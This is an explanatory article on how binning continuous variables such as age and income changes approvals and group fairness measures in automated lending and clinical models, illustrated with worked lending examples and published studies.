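# Binning continuous variables such as age and income, and its effect on the fairness of automated decisions

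## What is binning, and how is fairness between groups measured?

Binning replaces a continuous value, such as an age of 37 or an income of $41,300, with the interval it falls in. Each interval is called a bin, and the boundary between two bins is a cut point. Machine-learning texts also call binning discretization or bucketing. People who build decision systems for lending, public benefits or medicine usually bin their data before fitting any model, often out of habit. But binning can change whom the system approves, because a model that works from bins cannot use age to distinguish two people in the same age bin. Age and income often differ by race and sex, so changing the cut points can shift approvals and errors from one group to another.

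### Fixed-width, quantile and supervised bins

Fixed-width bins each span the same range. If twelve loan applicants are aged 22, 25, 29, 31, 34, 37, 42, 48, 53, 58, 66 and 79, ten-year bins starting at 20 hold three people in their twenties, three in their thirties, two in their forties and two in their fifties, and the two oldest applicants each have a bin to themselves. Quantile bins each hold the same number of people. Four quantile bins, called quartiles, divide the same applicants into 22–29, 31–37, 42–53 and 58–79. Both schemes group the applicants under 40 in the same way but differ for the older ones. The 53-year-old and the 58-year-old share a ten-year bin but not a quartile, and quartiles treat the 58-year-old the same as the 79-year-old.

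The contrast is starker for income, which has a long upper tail. Suppose the twelve applicants earn $9,000, $14,000, $18,000, $21,000, $24,000, $28,000, $33,000, $41,300, $55,000, $68,000, $95,000 and $310,000. It would take 32 bins of $10,000 to reach the top earner, and 23 of them would be empty. With only four fixed-width bins, each would span ($310,000 − $9,000) / 4 = $75,250.

| Bin | Four fixed-width bins | Four quantile bins |
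|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $9,000 to $84,250: ten people | $9,000 to $18,000: three people |
| Second | $84,250 to $159,500: one person | $21,000 to $28,000: three people |
| Third | $159,500 to $234,750: nobody | $33,000 to $55,000: three people |
| Highest | $234,750 to $310,000: one person | $68,000 to $310,000: three people |

The fixed-width bins separate the top earner from nearly everyone else and group together people whose incomes differ sevenfold. This happens because of the single $310,000 income. Without it, each bin would be $21,500 wide, and the four bins would hold six, two, two and one people. Dougherty, Kohavi and Sahami (1995) warned of this weakness to outliers in *Supervised and Unsupervised Discretization of Continuous Features*. For skewed data, a Google machine-learning course recommends quantile bins, which divide the crowded lower part of the range and put the tail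 in one bin.

Quantile bins can group very different values together. *Against quantiles* (Bennette and Vickers, 2012) describes a study of arsenic and bladder cancer in which the top quartile ran from 0.161 to 17.5 micrograms per gram of toenail, so the analysis treated people whose exposure differed a hundredfold as if it were the same. The paper also plots prostate cancer risk against PSA, a blood marker. The average risk in the top quartile was 30%, but it was 22% for men between the 75th and 85th percentiles and 54% for the top 5%. Quantile cut points also depend on the rest of the data. In two studies of colon cancer surgery that the paper compares, the lowest quartile of hospitals performed 57 or fewer operations in six years in one, and fewer than 61 in three years in the other.

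Unlike both of these schemes, supervised binning uses the outcome. An algorithm places the cut points where they best separate, for example, people who repaid from people who defaulted. Lenders often rate the resulting bins by weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a bin's share of all good outcomes to its share of all bad ones.

### From bins to numbers

Most models need numeric input, so bin labels have to be converted to numbers. One-hot encoding gives every bin its own yes-or-no variable, so a 37-year-old in the second of four age quartiles becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. Ordinal encoding gives the bin its rank, here 2. By default, *KBinsDiscretizer*, the binning tool in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, makes five quantile bins and one-hot encodes them.

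In logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, the encoding determines which shapes the model can fit. With one-hot encoding, the log-odds of repayment for someone in bin *j* are *a* + *b<sub>j</sub>*. Each bin has its own *b*, so predicted repayment can rise from the first age bin to the third and fall in the fourth. With ordinal encoding, the log-odds are *a* + *b* × *j*, so each step up to the next bin must add the same amount. The methods review *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* notes that scores such as 1, 2, 3 imply a metric, meaning that they set the distances between bins. This causes little distortion for ten-year age bins, which are evenly spaced, but more for the income quartiles. Their middle values are $14,000, $24,000, $41,300 and $95,000, so the model has to give a step of $10,000 at the bottom the same effect as a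 step of $53,700 at the top. Using the middle values as scores avoids this problem.

Decision trees, which split people by a series of yes-or-no questions, use only the order of the bins, not the spacing between them. They also gain little from binning. According to the scikit-learn documentation, one-hot bins make a linear model more flexible but a tree less flexible, because a tree can already split the raw variable anywhere.

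### Why designers bin, and what it costs

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) gives three common reasons for binning: outliers, privacy and easier interpretation. Binning limits the effect of outliers. If the top earner among the twelve incomes made $3.1 million instead of $310,000, the quartile and the prediction would stay the same. Binning also improves privacy, because a record that reads "58–79" fits more people than one that reads "66". This is the idea behind k-anonymity, a rule that each record must share its identifying values with at least *k* − 1 others.

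There is some direct evidence that binning makes models easier to understand. Zihni, Cisek and colleagues (2026), in *From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds*, asked 12 stroke clinicians to work with a model that predicted patients' recovery. Eight of them reported that raw values for blood pressure, cholesterol and glucose added needless detail and made the model harder to understand. Small changes in a reading altered the model's explanation in ways they considered clinically meaningless, because they reason in ranges.

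Statisticians have nonetheless objected to binning for decades. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) write that splitting a variable in two at its median loses as much statistical power, the chance of detecting a real relationship, as throwing away a third of the data. They also object that binning treats two people just either side of a cut point as very different when they are nearly identical. With the age quartiles above, a prediction can change between ages 53 and 58 but not between 58 and 79. Altman and Royston acknowledge that the loss of information can be quite small with four or five groups.

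How small depends on the bins. Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, built models of hip-fracture risk from English medical records and tested them on 61,563 women in Scotland. They scored each model by its c-index, roughly the probability that, of two women, the one with the earlier fracture had the higher predicted risk; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With samples of 2,000 fractures to learn from, the results were:

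| Treatment of age | c-index in Scotland |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.888 |
| Five-year bins | 0.885 |
| Ten-year bins | 0.874 |
| Four quantile bins | 0.864 |
| Three quantile bins | 0.843 |
| Two bins, split at the median | 0.798 |

Collins and colleagues conclude that nobody developing such a model should categorise continuous variables. Their results are strong evidence against using two or three bins, but rather weak evidence against five-year bins. Hip fracture is also a demanding test of binning age, because so much of the risk depends on age.

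Very narrow bins cause a different problem, which is that they may hold too few people to give a reliable average. Liu, Liu and Zhang (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Feature Discretization*, separate two sources of error when a model predicts the average outcome of a bin. One is the spread of the true values inside the bin, which shrinks as the bin narrows. The other is noise in the average, whose variance is σ²/*n* for a bin of *n* people, so it grows as the bin holds fewer people. In their test on a physics dataset, logistic regression with 100 bins scored 87.06 with all the training data and 83.72 with 1% of it. With five bins, the score fell only from 85.85 to 85.62. This matters most for fairness when a group is small, because bins made up mostly of that group may hold few people.

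Supervised cut points carry an extra risk because the same data are used to choose the cut point and to evaluate it. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, found that an "optimal" cut point taken from the data leads to serious bias. In the hip-fracture experiment, the effect was clearest in samples with only 25 fractures. Models that split each predictor at its optimal point had a c-index of 0.857 on the data used to choose the cut points, compared with 0.799 for models that used median splits. On the Scottish women, the two had nearly the same c-index, at 0.763 and 0.765.

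Binning can also improve accuracy when the alternative is a model that assumes the wrong shape for the data. Dougherty and colleagues tested a simple classifier, naive Bayes, in a version that assumed a bell curve for each continuous variable, and supervised binning improved its accuracy on 13 of 16 datasets. In the stroke study, after hearing from the clinicians, Zihni and colleagues refitted their models with cut points from medical guidelines and earlier stroke research. Accuracy fell in all three groups of patients, but the loss was statistically significant in only one. The other two losses were nearly as large, though hard to tell from chance with just over 500 patients in each group. In the group with the significant loss, the share of bad recoveries that the model correctly predicted fell from about 39% to 32%, while its accuracy on good recoveries did not worsen.

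### Measuring fairness between groups

An overall accuracy score hides shifts of that kind, so fairness measures count approvals and errors separately for each group. The groups are defined by a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment reaches an approval cutoff. (This cutoff applies to the model's prediction, unlike a cut point, which divides an input variable.) Two groups of 100 people apply.

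| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 50 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 30 |
| Would default | 40 | 50 |
| Would default, and approved | 12 | 10 |
| Selection rate | 60/100 = 60% | 40/100 = 40% |
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 80% | 30/50 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 12/40 = 30% | 10/50 = 20% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the lender approves. The true positive rate is the share it approves among group members who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share it approves among those who would default. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, defines the equalized odds difference as the larger of the gaps between groups in the true and false positive rates. Here the gaps are 20 and 10 percentage points, so the equalized odds difference is 0.20. A value of 0 would mean that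 the groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

Equal error rates would not make the selection rates equal. If the lender approved group B's repayers and defaulters at the same rates as group A's, it would approve 40 repayers and 15 defaulters in group B. That is 55% of the group, compared with 60% of group A. The remaining five-point gap comes from the different numbers of people in each group who would repay.

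Analysts can compare two selection rates by subtraction or by division, and the answers can disagree about whether things got better. In the table the difference is 20 points and the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. Let the lender now raise its approval cutoff until it approves 30% of group A and 15% of group B. The difference has narrowed to 15 points, which looks like progress. The ratio has fallen to 0.50, which looks like the opposite. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the identity behind this:

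1 − ratio = difference / larger rate

The difference shrank by a quarter while the larger rate halved, so the difference divided by the larger rate rose from 0.33 to 0.50. Changing the bins can have the same effect whenever it changes how many people the lender approves overall.

Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. In their example, the false positive rates are 2% for Black defendants and 1% for white defendants, which look almost equal because they differ by only one percentage point, although one is double the other. The advice is sound for rare errors, but the ratio depends on which decision is counted. In the lending example, the ratio of *refusal* rates improved from 0.67 (40/60) to 0.82 (70/85), while the ratio of approval rates got worse. The difference is the same whether one counts approvals or refusals. It seems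 safest to report the rates themselves. Fairlearn also cautions against treating a ratio above 0.8 as proof of fairness, since that "four-fifths rule" comes from US federal employment law and has no validity outside it.

### Predictors, outcomes and protected attributes

So far the binned variable has been a predictor, which is an input to the model. Predictors are the main subject here. Moving their cut points changes the model's predictions and can change the decisions.

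Designers also bin the outcomes that models predict. UCI Adult, the most popular dataset in fairness research, splits income at $50,000 to make a yes-or-no target. Moving that threshold changes who counts as a correct "yes". Simson and colleagues avoided the dataset partly because earlier work had shown that this arbitrary threshold strongly affects accuracy for certain groups. Any such problem also affects true and false positive rates, because both are measured against the binned outcome.

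Dividing the protected attribute into groups changes the fairness comparison but not the decisions themselves. An analyst might compare the largest racial group with everyone else combined, or compare every pair of groups and report the widest gap. If the lending example also had a group C, also of 100 people, with a selection rate of 70%, groups B and C combined would have a selection rate of 55%. That is only five points below group A, although the gap between B and C is 30 points. The issue is greater with age, because an audit for age discrimination needs age groups and somebody has to choose where they begin and end.

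## How does the placement of cut points change who is approved?

A model that works from bins gives everyone in a bin the same prediction, usually the average outcome of the bin's members. If that average lies on one side of the approval cutoff and a member's own chance of repaying lies on the other, binning changes the decision for that person. The cut points determine how many people this affects and which groups they belong to.

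### An invented lending example

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and it considers only income. The groups differ only in what they earn, so people with the same income have the same chance of repaying in either group. The lender has enough past records to know the chance at each income exactly.

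| Income | Chance of repaying | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.4 | 50 | 250 |
| $15,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 250 |
| $25,000 | 0.6 | 150 | 200 |
| $35,000 | 0.7 | 200 | 150 |
| $45,000 | 0.8 | 250 | 100 |
| $55,000 | 0.9 | 250 | 50 |

Without bins, a lender that requires at least a 0.64 chance of repaying approves everyone who earns $35,000 or more, which is 70% of group A and 30% of group B. Raising the cutoff to 0.66 doesn't change who is approved, because nobody's chance of repaying is between 0.6 and 0.7.

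Now the lender sorts incomes into three $20,000 bins, with cut points at $20,000 and $40,000. The middle bin holds 350 people who earn $25,000 and 350 who earn $35,000, so its average is (350 × 0.6 + 350 × 0.7) / 700 = 0.65. The bottom bin averages 0.454 and the top bin 0.846. If the lender raises its approval threshold from 0.64 to 0.66, it goes from approving all 700 people in the middle bin to refusing all of them.

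| | No bins, cutoff 0.64 or 0.66 | Three bins, cutoff 0.66 | Three bins, cutoff 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A | 70% | 50% | 85% |
| Selection rate, B | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Difference in selection rates | 40 points | 35 points | 35 points |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| True positive rate, A | 565/725 = 77.9% | 425/725 = 58.6% | 655/725 = 90.3% |
| True positive rate, B | 230/575 = 40.0% | 125/575 = 21.7% | 350/575 = 60.9% |
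| False positive rate, A | 135/275 = 49.1% | 75/275 = 27.3% | 195/275 = 70.9% |
| False positive rate, B | 70/425 = 16.5% | 25/425 = 5.9% | 150/425 = 35.3% |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.356 |

Even without bins, the groups have very different error rates, although the lender knows everyone's chance of repaying and applies the same rule to all. Most of group B's repayers miss the cutoff because they earn less than $35,000. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) show in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that such differences are expected whenever groups differ in their distribution of risk. Isolating the effect of binning therefore requires comparing the binned results with the unbinned ones, not with a gap of zero.

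Compared in that way, the three fairness measures give different results for the effect of the bins. The ratio of selection rates gets much worse at 0.66 and much better at 0.64, while the difference in selection rates narrows by five points at both. The equalized odds difference barely changes, so an auditor who looked only at that measure would conclude that the bins hardly mattered. This is partly because it equals the larger of two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. At 0.64, the true positive gap shrinks from 38 to 29 points, but the false positive gap grows from 33 to 36 and becomes the larger one. At 0.66, the false positive gap shrinks by 11 points, but this doesn't affect the measure because the true positive gap is still larger.

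At 0.66, only the $35,000 earners lose their loans. There are 200 of them in group A and 150 in group B, so group A loses 29% of its former approvals and group B loses half. Seventy per cent of these earners would have repaid.

These refusals also cost the lender money. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the best cutoff from the costs and benefits of each decision. For a loan, their rule reduces to approving when

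chance of repaying ≥ loss from a default / (gain from a repayment + loss from a default)

A lender that gains $340 from each repayment and loses $660 from each default should use a cutoff of 0.66. If it gains $360 and loses $640, the cutoff should be 0.64. At 0.66, the lender gives up an expected profit of 0.7 × $340 − 0.3 × $660 = $40 on each $35,000 earner it refuses. At 0.64, it takes an expected loss of 0.4 × $640 − 0.6 × $360 = $40 on each $25,000 earner it approves. So the better ratio of 0.59 comes from loans that lose money on average, and 80 of the 200 extra borrowers in group B would default. Whether the extra approvals are good for group B depends on how much a default harms the borrower.

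### Why two bins can do better than three

Suppose the lender uses two equal-frequency bins instead. The cut point then falls at $30,000, with 1,000 people on each side. The lower bin averages 0.505 and the upper bin 0.795, so at either cutoff the lender approves everyone who earns $35,000 or more. Two bins lose more information than three, but the decisions are exactly the same as without binning because the cut point falls at the income where the unbinned model switches from refusing to approving.

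Quantile binning succeeds here mainly because of where its cut points fall. Three quantile bins, as nearly equal as these incomes allow, would hold 650, 700 and 650 people and would be identical to the three $20,000 bins. Fixed-width bins can also work. If the $20,000 bins start at $10,000, the cut points are $10,000, $30,000 and $50,000, and the lender again makes the same decisions as it would without binning.

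Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar point about binning a model's output, as when a court receives a risk score of "low", "medium" or "high". If the court draws its line between two of these categories, the decisions are the same as with a cutoff on the original risk estimates. Binning an input without changing the decisions is harder, because most models have several inputs. Suppose a past default lowers an applicant's chance of repaying by 0.1. At a cutoff of 0.66, the decision boundary is then $40,000 for people with a past default and $30,000 for everyone else, so income needs cut points at both. With ten or twenty inputs, the boundary for income can fall almost anywhere, and no short list of cut points will match it for everybody.

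Even with one input, a binning scheme that works at one approval cutoff can fail at another. The table gives the selection rates of groups A and B at six cutoffs.

| Approval cutoff | No bins | Three $20,000 bins | Two equal-frequency bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 95% and 75% | 85% and 50% | 100% and 100% |
| 0.55 | 85% and 50% | 85% and 50% | 70% and 30% |
| 0.64 | 70% and 30% | 85% and 50% | 70% and 30% |
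| 0.66 | 70% and 30% | 50% and 15% | 70% and 30% |
| 0.75 | 50% and 15% | 50% and 15% | 70% and 30% |
| 0.85 | 25% and 5% | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

At cutoffs of 0.55 and 0.75, the three bins reproduce the unbinned decisions, but the two bins do not. At 0.85, both schemes remove the gap in selection rates, but only because nobody gets a loan. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) criticises the difference in selection rates as a fairness measure because its value depends on the chosen cutoff, and a difference of zero at one cutoff does not guarantee zero at another.

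Error rates also change with the cutoff, and raising it can narrow the gap between groups in one rate while widening the gap in another. In tests described in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), raising the cutoff brought the gap in false positive rates close to zero, while the gap in false negative rates approached its maximum of one. The effect is milder in the lending example. When the lender with three bins raises its cutoff from 0.64 to 0.66, the gap in false positive rates falls from 36 to 21 points, and the gap in true positive rates, which is the same size as the gap in false negative rates, rises from 29 to 37. Anyone comparing binning schemes for fairness should therefore test them over the whole range of cutoffs the lender might use.

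### Who is near the boundary

When binning moves the income at which approvals begin, each group's selection rate changes by the share of its members who earn between the old and new boundaries. At a cutoff of 0.66, the three bins move the boundary from $30,000 to $40,000. That range includes 20% of group A and 15% of group B, so the difference in selection rates narrows by five points. But the ratio of group B's rate to group A's falls, because the people who lose approval were a larger share of group B's approvals. This will often happen to a lower-earning group, since its qualifying members tend to be just above the boundary.

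When few people are involved, moving a cut point can change the decisions for only one group. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with eight "red" and eight "blue" people ranked by income. Four equal-size bins put three red people and one blue person in the lowest bin, and one red person and three blue people in the next. A lender that refused only the lowest bin would approve five red people and seven blue people. If it moved the cut point up by two places, it would refuse two more blue people. Each group would then have five approvals, although no red person would be better off.

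A group can also suffer because many of its members share a bin. In the lending example, half of group B but only 15% of group A fall in the bottom $20,000 bin, where the model gives the same score to people with a 0.5 chance of repaying and people with a 0.4 chance. This makes no difference at high cutoffs, where the lender would refuse them all even if it used exact incomes. At a cutoff of 0.46, a lender using exact incomes would approve the $15,000 earners, but a lender using bins would refuse them because their bin averages 0.454. Binning therefore lowers group A's selection rate from 95% to 85% and group B's from 75% to 50%. At a cutoff of 0.45, binning would instead help group B, because the lender would approve the whole bin.

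The model gives everyone in the middle bin the bin's average of 0.65, which underrates every $35,000 earner by 0.05 and overrates every $25,000 earner by 0.05, regardless of group. A gap between groups can still arise if one group has more members where the model errs for everyone. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a model that errs differently for similar members of two groups. Comparing group averages cannot separate the two causes, and both can occur together. In synthetic data modelled on a US hospital algorithm, Modenesi and colleagues found that the predictions understated illness for about a third of the records. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between Black and white patients remained within it. Better cut points can only help with errors that come from the bins, so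 if the model errs for another reason, finer bins may not change the gap.

There is evidence from real lending that imprecise information can lower a group's approval rate, though it concerns noisy credit scores rather than bins. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses a model of the US mortgage market to estimate the effect of making credit scores as precise for minority applicants as for others. Minority approval rates would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. For low-income applicants, the gap would narrow by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores would also lead lenders to refuse some risky borrowers they now approve.

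Less detail can also make a fairness measure look better. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed this by applying a rule to data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, that detains anyone with a 25% or higher risk of violent reoffending. The false positive rate, here the share of people who would not reoffend that the rule detains, was much higher for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger sets and gave everyone in a set its average risk. The false positive rates became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.57, down from 0.76. AUC is the probability that a person who reoffends scores higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is chance. In the lending example, the three bins at a cutoff of 0.66 also narrow both error gaps, but they do so by denying loans to 350 people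 who qualify.

### Fairness of scores and fairness of decisions

Some fairness measures apply to the scores themselves, before any approval cutoff. Bins affect these measures too, and theory gives a precise result. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider two kinds of unfairness. Error imbalance is the difference in average score between members of two groups who have the same outcome, such as repayers in A and repayers in B. Miscalibration is the difference in actual outcomes between members of two groups who have the same score. Each is a weighted sum that gives most weight to outcomes or scores where there are many people from both groups. If the people with each score repay at the rate it predicts, as they do when the score is a bin average, then

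error imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of repayers − A's share of defaulters)

The last factor is 0.558 − 0.393 = 0.165 under every binning scheme, because group A always has 725 of the 1,300 repayers and 275 of the 700 defaulters. But coarser bins raise the mean squared error, and therefore the total.

| | No bins | Three $20,000 bins | Two equal-frequency bins |
|---|---|---|---|
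| Mean squared error | 0.2000 | 0.2025 | 0.2065 |
| Error imbalance | 0.0330 | 0.0302 | 0.0255 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0032 | 0.0085 |
| Total | 0.0330 | 0.0334 | 0.0340 |

The total grows only slightly, but its make-up changes. Binning pulls scores together, so the average scores of group A's and group B's repayers move closer, but the same score no longer corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups. In the upper of the two equal-frequency bins, 80.7% of group A's members would repay but only 76.7% of group B's, because A's members earn more within the bin. A lender that added group membership to the binned data could act on that difference.

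The two-bin scheme has the largest total, but at cutoffs of 0.64 and 0.66 it changes no decisions, while the three-bin scheme changes hundreds. Elzayn and Goldin's identity is therefore a poor way to predict which cut points will change approvals, though it is useful for judging scores that people will read and interpret.

### Why linear models and trees react differently

When a model has only one input, the type of model stops mattering once that input is binned and one-hot encoded. The scikit-learn example *Using KBinsDiscretizer to discretize continuous features* fits a linear regression and a decision tree to 100 points scattered around a wave-shaped curve. On the raw variable, the linear regression can only fit a straight line, while the tree follows the curve in steps. After one-hot encoding with ten bins, the two models make the same predictions, because each can only give one value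 per bin. The effect of binning therefore depends on how well each model would have fit the data without it.

In the lending example, the chance of repaying rises by 0.1 for every $10,000 of income. A linear model and a tree with enough splits can both fit this perfectly from raw incomes, so binning the incomes can only worsen their fit.

The result changes if repayment follows a curve. In this example, the applicants are the same, but those with incomes of $5,000 and $15,000 have a 0.4 chance of repaying and everyone else has a 0.7 chance. The table compares a straight line fitted by least squares to raw income, a straight line fitted to the rank of each applicant's $20,000 bin (1, 2 or 3), and one-hot bins.

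| Income | True chance | Line on raw income | Line on bin rank | One-hot bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| $15,000 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| $25,000 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| $35,000 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| $45,000 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| $55,000 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

At a cutoff of 0.66, the linear model on raw income approves only people who earn $45,000 or more, which is 50% of group A and 15% of group B. With one-hot bins, the model can follow the curve, so it approves everyone who earns $25,000 or more, which is 85% of A and 50% of B. The same $20,000 bins halved group B's approvals in the original example, but here they more than triple its selection rate, and the extra borrowers do qualify. Ranking the bins doesn't help, because the model still has to fit a straight line. A tree reaches the same decisions without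 bins by splitting raw income at a point between $15,000 and $25,000.

Lenders who use logistic regression bin their variables partly because binning allows for nonlinear relationships while still letting an analyst check that each step is plausible. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) lists this as an advantage of the method.

Liu and colleagues propose a method that keeps the flexibility of bins but removes the jumps between them. The model learns a value for each cut point instead of each bin, and draws a straight line between neighbouring cut points. An income of $35,000 lies three quarters of the way from $20,000 to $40,000, so its prediction is a quarter of the value at $20,000 plus three quarters of the value at $40,000. In the original lending example, those values would be 0.55 and 0.75, giving the correct prediction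 of 0.70. People earning $25,000 would also get their correct 0.60, and the $20,000 bins would no longer change any decisions. On a physics dataset, the method raised the score of a logistic regression with five bins from 74.99 to 77.07, close to the 77.29 that ordinary binning reached with 100 bins.

Tree models often bin continuous variables, even though they appear not to. Lenders and others often use gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. To save time, most software for this method first sorts every variable into bins. *Quantized Training of Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (2022) explains that the trees can then split only at the bin boundaries. Labovich (2025), in *A Case for Library-Level k-Means Binning in Histogram Gradient-Boosted Trees*, reports that the major packages use quantile bins, commonly 255 of them.

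With so many bins, the loss is usually negligible, but the type of bin can still matter. On a dataset called "credit", Labovich measured an AUC of 0.857 both with quantile bins and with every possible split, but only 0.827 with 255 fixed-width bins. A few extreme values had probably stretched the fixed-width bins, as the $310,000 income did among the twelve applicants. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, the choice made almost no difference. Even 255 quantile bins can group extreme values with ordinary ones. Among a million people, 1,000 with extreme values would share a bin with about 3,000 others. A model could therefore distinguish less well among members of a small group with unusual incomes, even if its designer never chose to bin anything. Labovich did not compare groups, so how often this happens is unknown.

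Even a tree trained on raw values has to put its cut points somewhere in the gaps between the values it has seen. Suppose a tree splits the lending data between incomes of $25,000 and $35,000, and then someone with an income of $28,000 applies. Galili and Meilijson (2016), in *Splitting matters*, found that some software packages cut at the midpoint, here $30,000, and would refuse the new applicant, while others count every income above $25,000 as high and would approve. They calculate that a split based on ten observations can misclassify about 9% of new cases under the second rule and about 4% at the midpoint. The choice matters most for splits based on few people, since with 100 observations the figures fall to about 0.9% and 0.4%.

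## Does coarser information help or harm a disadvantaged group?

In the lending example, the same three income bins halved group B's selection rate at one approval cutoff and raised it by two thirds at another. One example can't settle whether coarse information generally hurts a poorer group, but two theorems in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) suggest it does. Other economists, and psychologists who design hiring tests, have argued that hiding detail from a decision-maker can help such a group. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each side compares coarse information with a different alternative.

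### Kleinberg and Mullainathan's two theorems

In the model, a decision-maker that can accept only a limited number of applicants, such as a college or a lender with a fixed budget, ranks them and accepts from the top down. Each applicant has features *x*, such as income, and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function *f*(*x*) gives the applicant's true merit, which for a loan would be the chance of repaying. Two applicants with the same features have the same merit, whatever their group.

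A simplified ranking sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell *C* the cell's average merit:

θ(*C*) = Σ μ(*x*, γ) *f*(*x*) / Σ μ(*x*, γ)

Here μ(*x*, γ) is the fraction of all applicants who have features *x* and belong to group γ, and both sums run over the cell. The lender's income bins work this way, and the middle bin has a θ of 0.65.

Group D's disadvantage consists entirely in which features its members have. The model's disadvantage condition requires that whenever *f*(*x*) > *f*(*x*′),

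μ(*x*, A) / μ(*x*, D) > μ(*x*′, A) / μ(*x*′, D)

In other words, the ratio of A's members to D's must rise with every step up in merit. The lending example meets this condition, with group B as the disadvantaged group. The ratio is 50/250 = 0.2 at $5,000 and rises through 0.4, 0.75, 1.33 and 2.5 to 5 at $55,000.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a ranking by its efficiency (the average merit of the people accepted) and its equity (the disadvantaged group's share of those people). They call a ranking strictly improvable if another ranking does at least as well on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for some number. Their first theorem is that every simple ranking is strictly improvable. Their second is that if a ranking ignores group membership and puts people of different merit in the same cell, splitting its cells by group raises its efficiency and lowers its equity.

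The proof of the first theorem is short when a cell contains both groups at the same feature values. The cell's average merit is lower than that of its best members, some of whom belong to group D. Moving a few of these group D members into their own cell ranks them ahead of the cell they left. The decision-maker then accepts people of higher merit sooner, and more of them come from group D. Most of the proof deals with a harder case, in which every cell of mixed merit contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that somebody from group A must then outrank somebody from group D with identical features, and that correcting this improves both measures.

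The second theorem follows from the disadvantage condition. In any cell whose members differ in merit, group A has relatively more people near the top and group D relatively more near the bottom, so A's average is higher. Splitting the cell by group therefore moves its A members up the ranking and its D members down. The new ranking is more accurate on average, but it puts members of D below members of A who have the same features.

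Income bins don't fit the original definition of a simple ranking, which assumes yes-or-no features and requires each cell to fix some of them and leave the others open. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a general version that allows any finite list of feature values, provided that in each cell the values found in one group include all the values found in the other. A bin that ignores group membership meets this condition because it contains both groups at every income in its range. Both theorems therefore cover interval bins of a continuous variable with finitely many recorded values, such as income in dollars or age in years. The proofs also assume that no two sets of applicants have the same average merit by coincidence. The round numbers in the lending example violate this assumption, but direct calculation gives the results the theorems predict.

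The theorems have two limits. They require every cell's score to be its true average, which holds for a table of bin averages or a decision tree but not necessarily for a logistic regression that adds up the effects of several binned inputs. The disadvantage condition also requires more than a lower overall average for group D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a population with two yes-or-no features in which average merit is 0.182 for group A and 0.174 for group D. Yet D has the higher average both among people with the first feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among those without it (0.05 against 0.047), an instance of Simpson's paradox. In this population, adding group membership to a ranking based on the first feature helps group D. Anyone applying the theorems to real incomes would need to compare the groups at every income level.

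### How bins make group membership useful

The second theorem's effect is large in the lending example. The middle bin holds 350 people from each group, with incomes of $25,000 or $35,000. Group A has 200 members at the higher income and group B has 150, so A's average chance of repaying is 230/350 = 0.657 and B's is 225/350 = 0.643. At a cutoff of 0.65, a lender that uses only the bins approves everyone in the middle bin. A lender that also uses group membership approves A's members in that bin and refuses B's members with the same incomes. Group B's selection rate falls from 50% to 15%, while A's stays at 85%. The lender now refuses people in group B with a 0.7 chance of repaying and lends to people in group A with a 0.6 chance.

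The lender gains very little by using group membership to refuse Group B's members in the middle bin. The cutoff of 0.65 is the break-even repayment rate for a lender that gains $350 from each repayment and loses $650 from each default. Group B's members in the middle bin would produce 225 repayments and 125 defaults, so refusing them saves $2,500. Switching from bins to exact incomes would raise profit by $17,500, and using group membership would then add nothing to profit.

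Wider bins make group membership more useful to a lender. In the upper of the two equal-frequency bins, group A's average was 0.807 and group B's was 0.767. At a cutoff of 0.79, just below the bin's overall average, a lender would approve 70% of A and 30% of B if it ignored group membership, but 70% of A and nobody in B if it used it.

In what economists call statistical discrimination, a decision-maker doesn't dislike a group but uses membership in it as a proxy for something it can't see. In older economic models, employers lack the information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a decision-maker has the same incentive to use group membership when it discards information it has.

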